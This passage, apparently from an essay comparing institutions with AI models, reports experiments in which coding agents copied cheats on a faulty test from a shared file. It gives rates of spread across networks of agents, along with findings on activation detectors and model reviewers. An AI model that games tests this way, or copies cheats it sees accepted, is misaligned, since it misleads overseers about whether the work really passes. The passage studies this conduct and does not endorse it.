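Some of this may be simple copying, since the file showed agents code that passed. But the label mattered too, because copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. Vaid also trained a detector on a small open model's internal activity to recognize a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant receiving explicit permission, an accepted cheat registered at 0.49 and the same cheat without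 labels at 0.35. The error ranges overlap, so this is only a hint that the label worked as permission. It does show that researchers can sometimes read a little of what is happening inside a model.

The experiments also complicate the argument about copies. Vaid had another copy of gpt-5.6-luna review the work, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A copy acting as reviewer could therefore catch errors that copies acting as workers often made. Yet 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, cheated anyway.

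Honest agents could dissent, but timing mattered. After one agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the file left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 percent if the file already showed it as accepted. Burke similarly approved SIOP-62 under pressure despite his own criticisms.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the networks without warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem, so the habit did not always last. It lasted better within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted there, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared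 with 32 percent of the others.

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results still undermine the idea that a model's objective lies wholly in its parameters. Part of what these agents pursued came from a shared file, much as part of what Power's staff pursued came from their rules for scoring a success.

### Which differences survive

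The examples of Merton's officials and Vaid's agents show that two of the contrasts between institutions and models are too simple. Both can acquire aims that nobody chose, and both hold some of those aims in shared records and customs. Dissent is possible in both, but it works badly once an authority has approved the wrong thing.

The difference in variety remains. Power's critics came from other services and professions, whereas Vaid's networks contained only one model. Developers could reduce this difference, perhaps by mixing models. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another team's experiments, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so no developer's models are a dependable source of dissent.

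Both errors and corrections can spread faster through trained models than through institutions. American planners left fire out of their calculations for decades, whereas an error in a model's parameters, or a correction to them, reaches every copy on the day of release. Developers can also run the same model thousands of times with one sentence changed, as Vaid did. Nobody could rerun the Air Force's history without the Navy to see which of its aims came from rivalry.

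The largest remaining difference is in what obstructs correction. By November 1960 Eisenhower knew much of what was wrong with SIOP-62, because people could read its criteria and tell him, but officers who liked the plan defended it. A developer doesn't have to persuade a model before retraining it, at least while models can't manipulate their training in the way Højmark and Newman worry about. But the developer may not know what needs correcting. The CoinRun agent changed its behaviour readily once researchers moved the coin, but they had no reason to move it while the agent's record was perfect.
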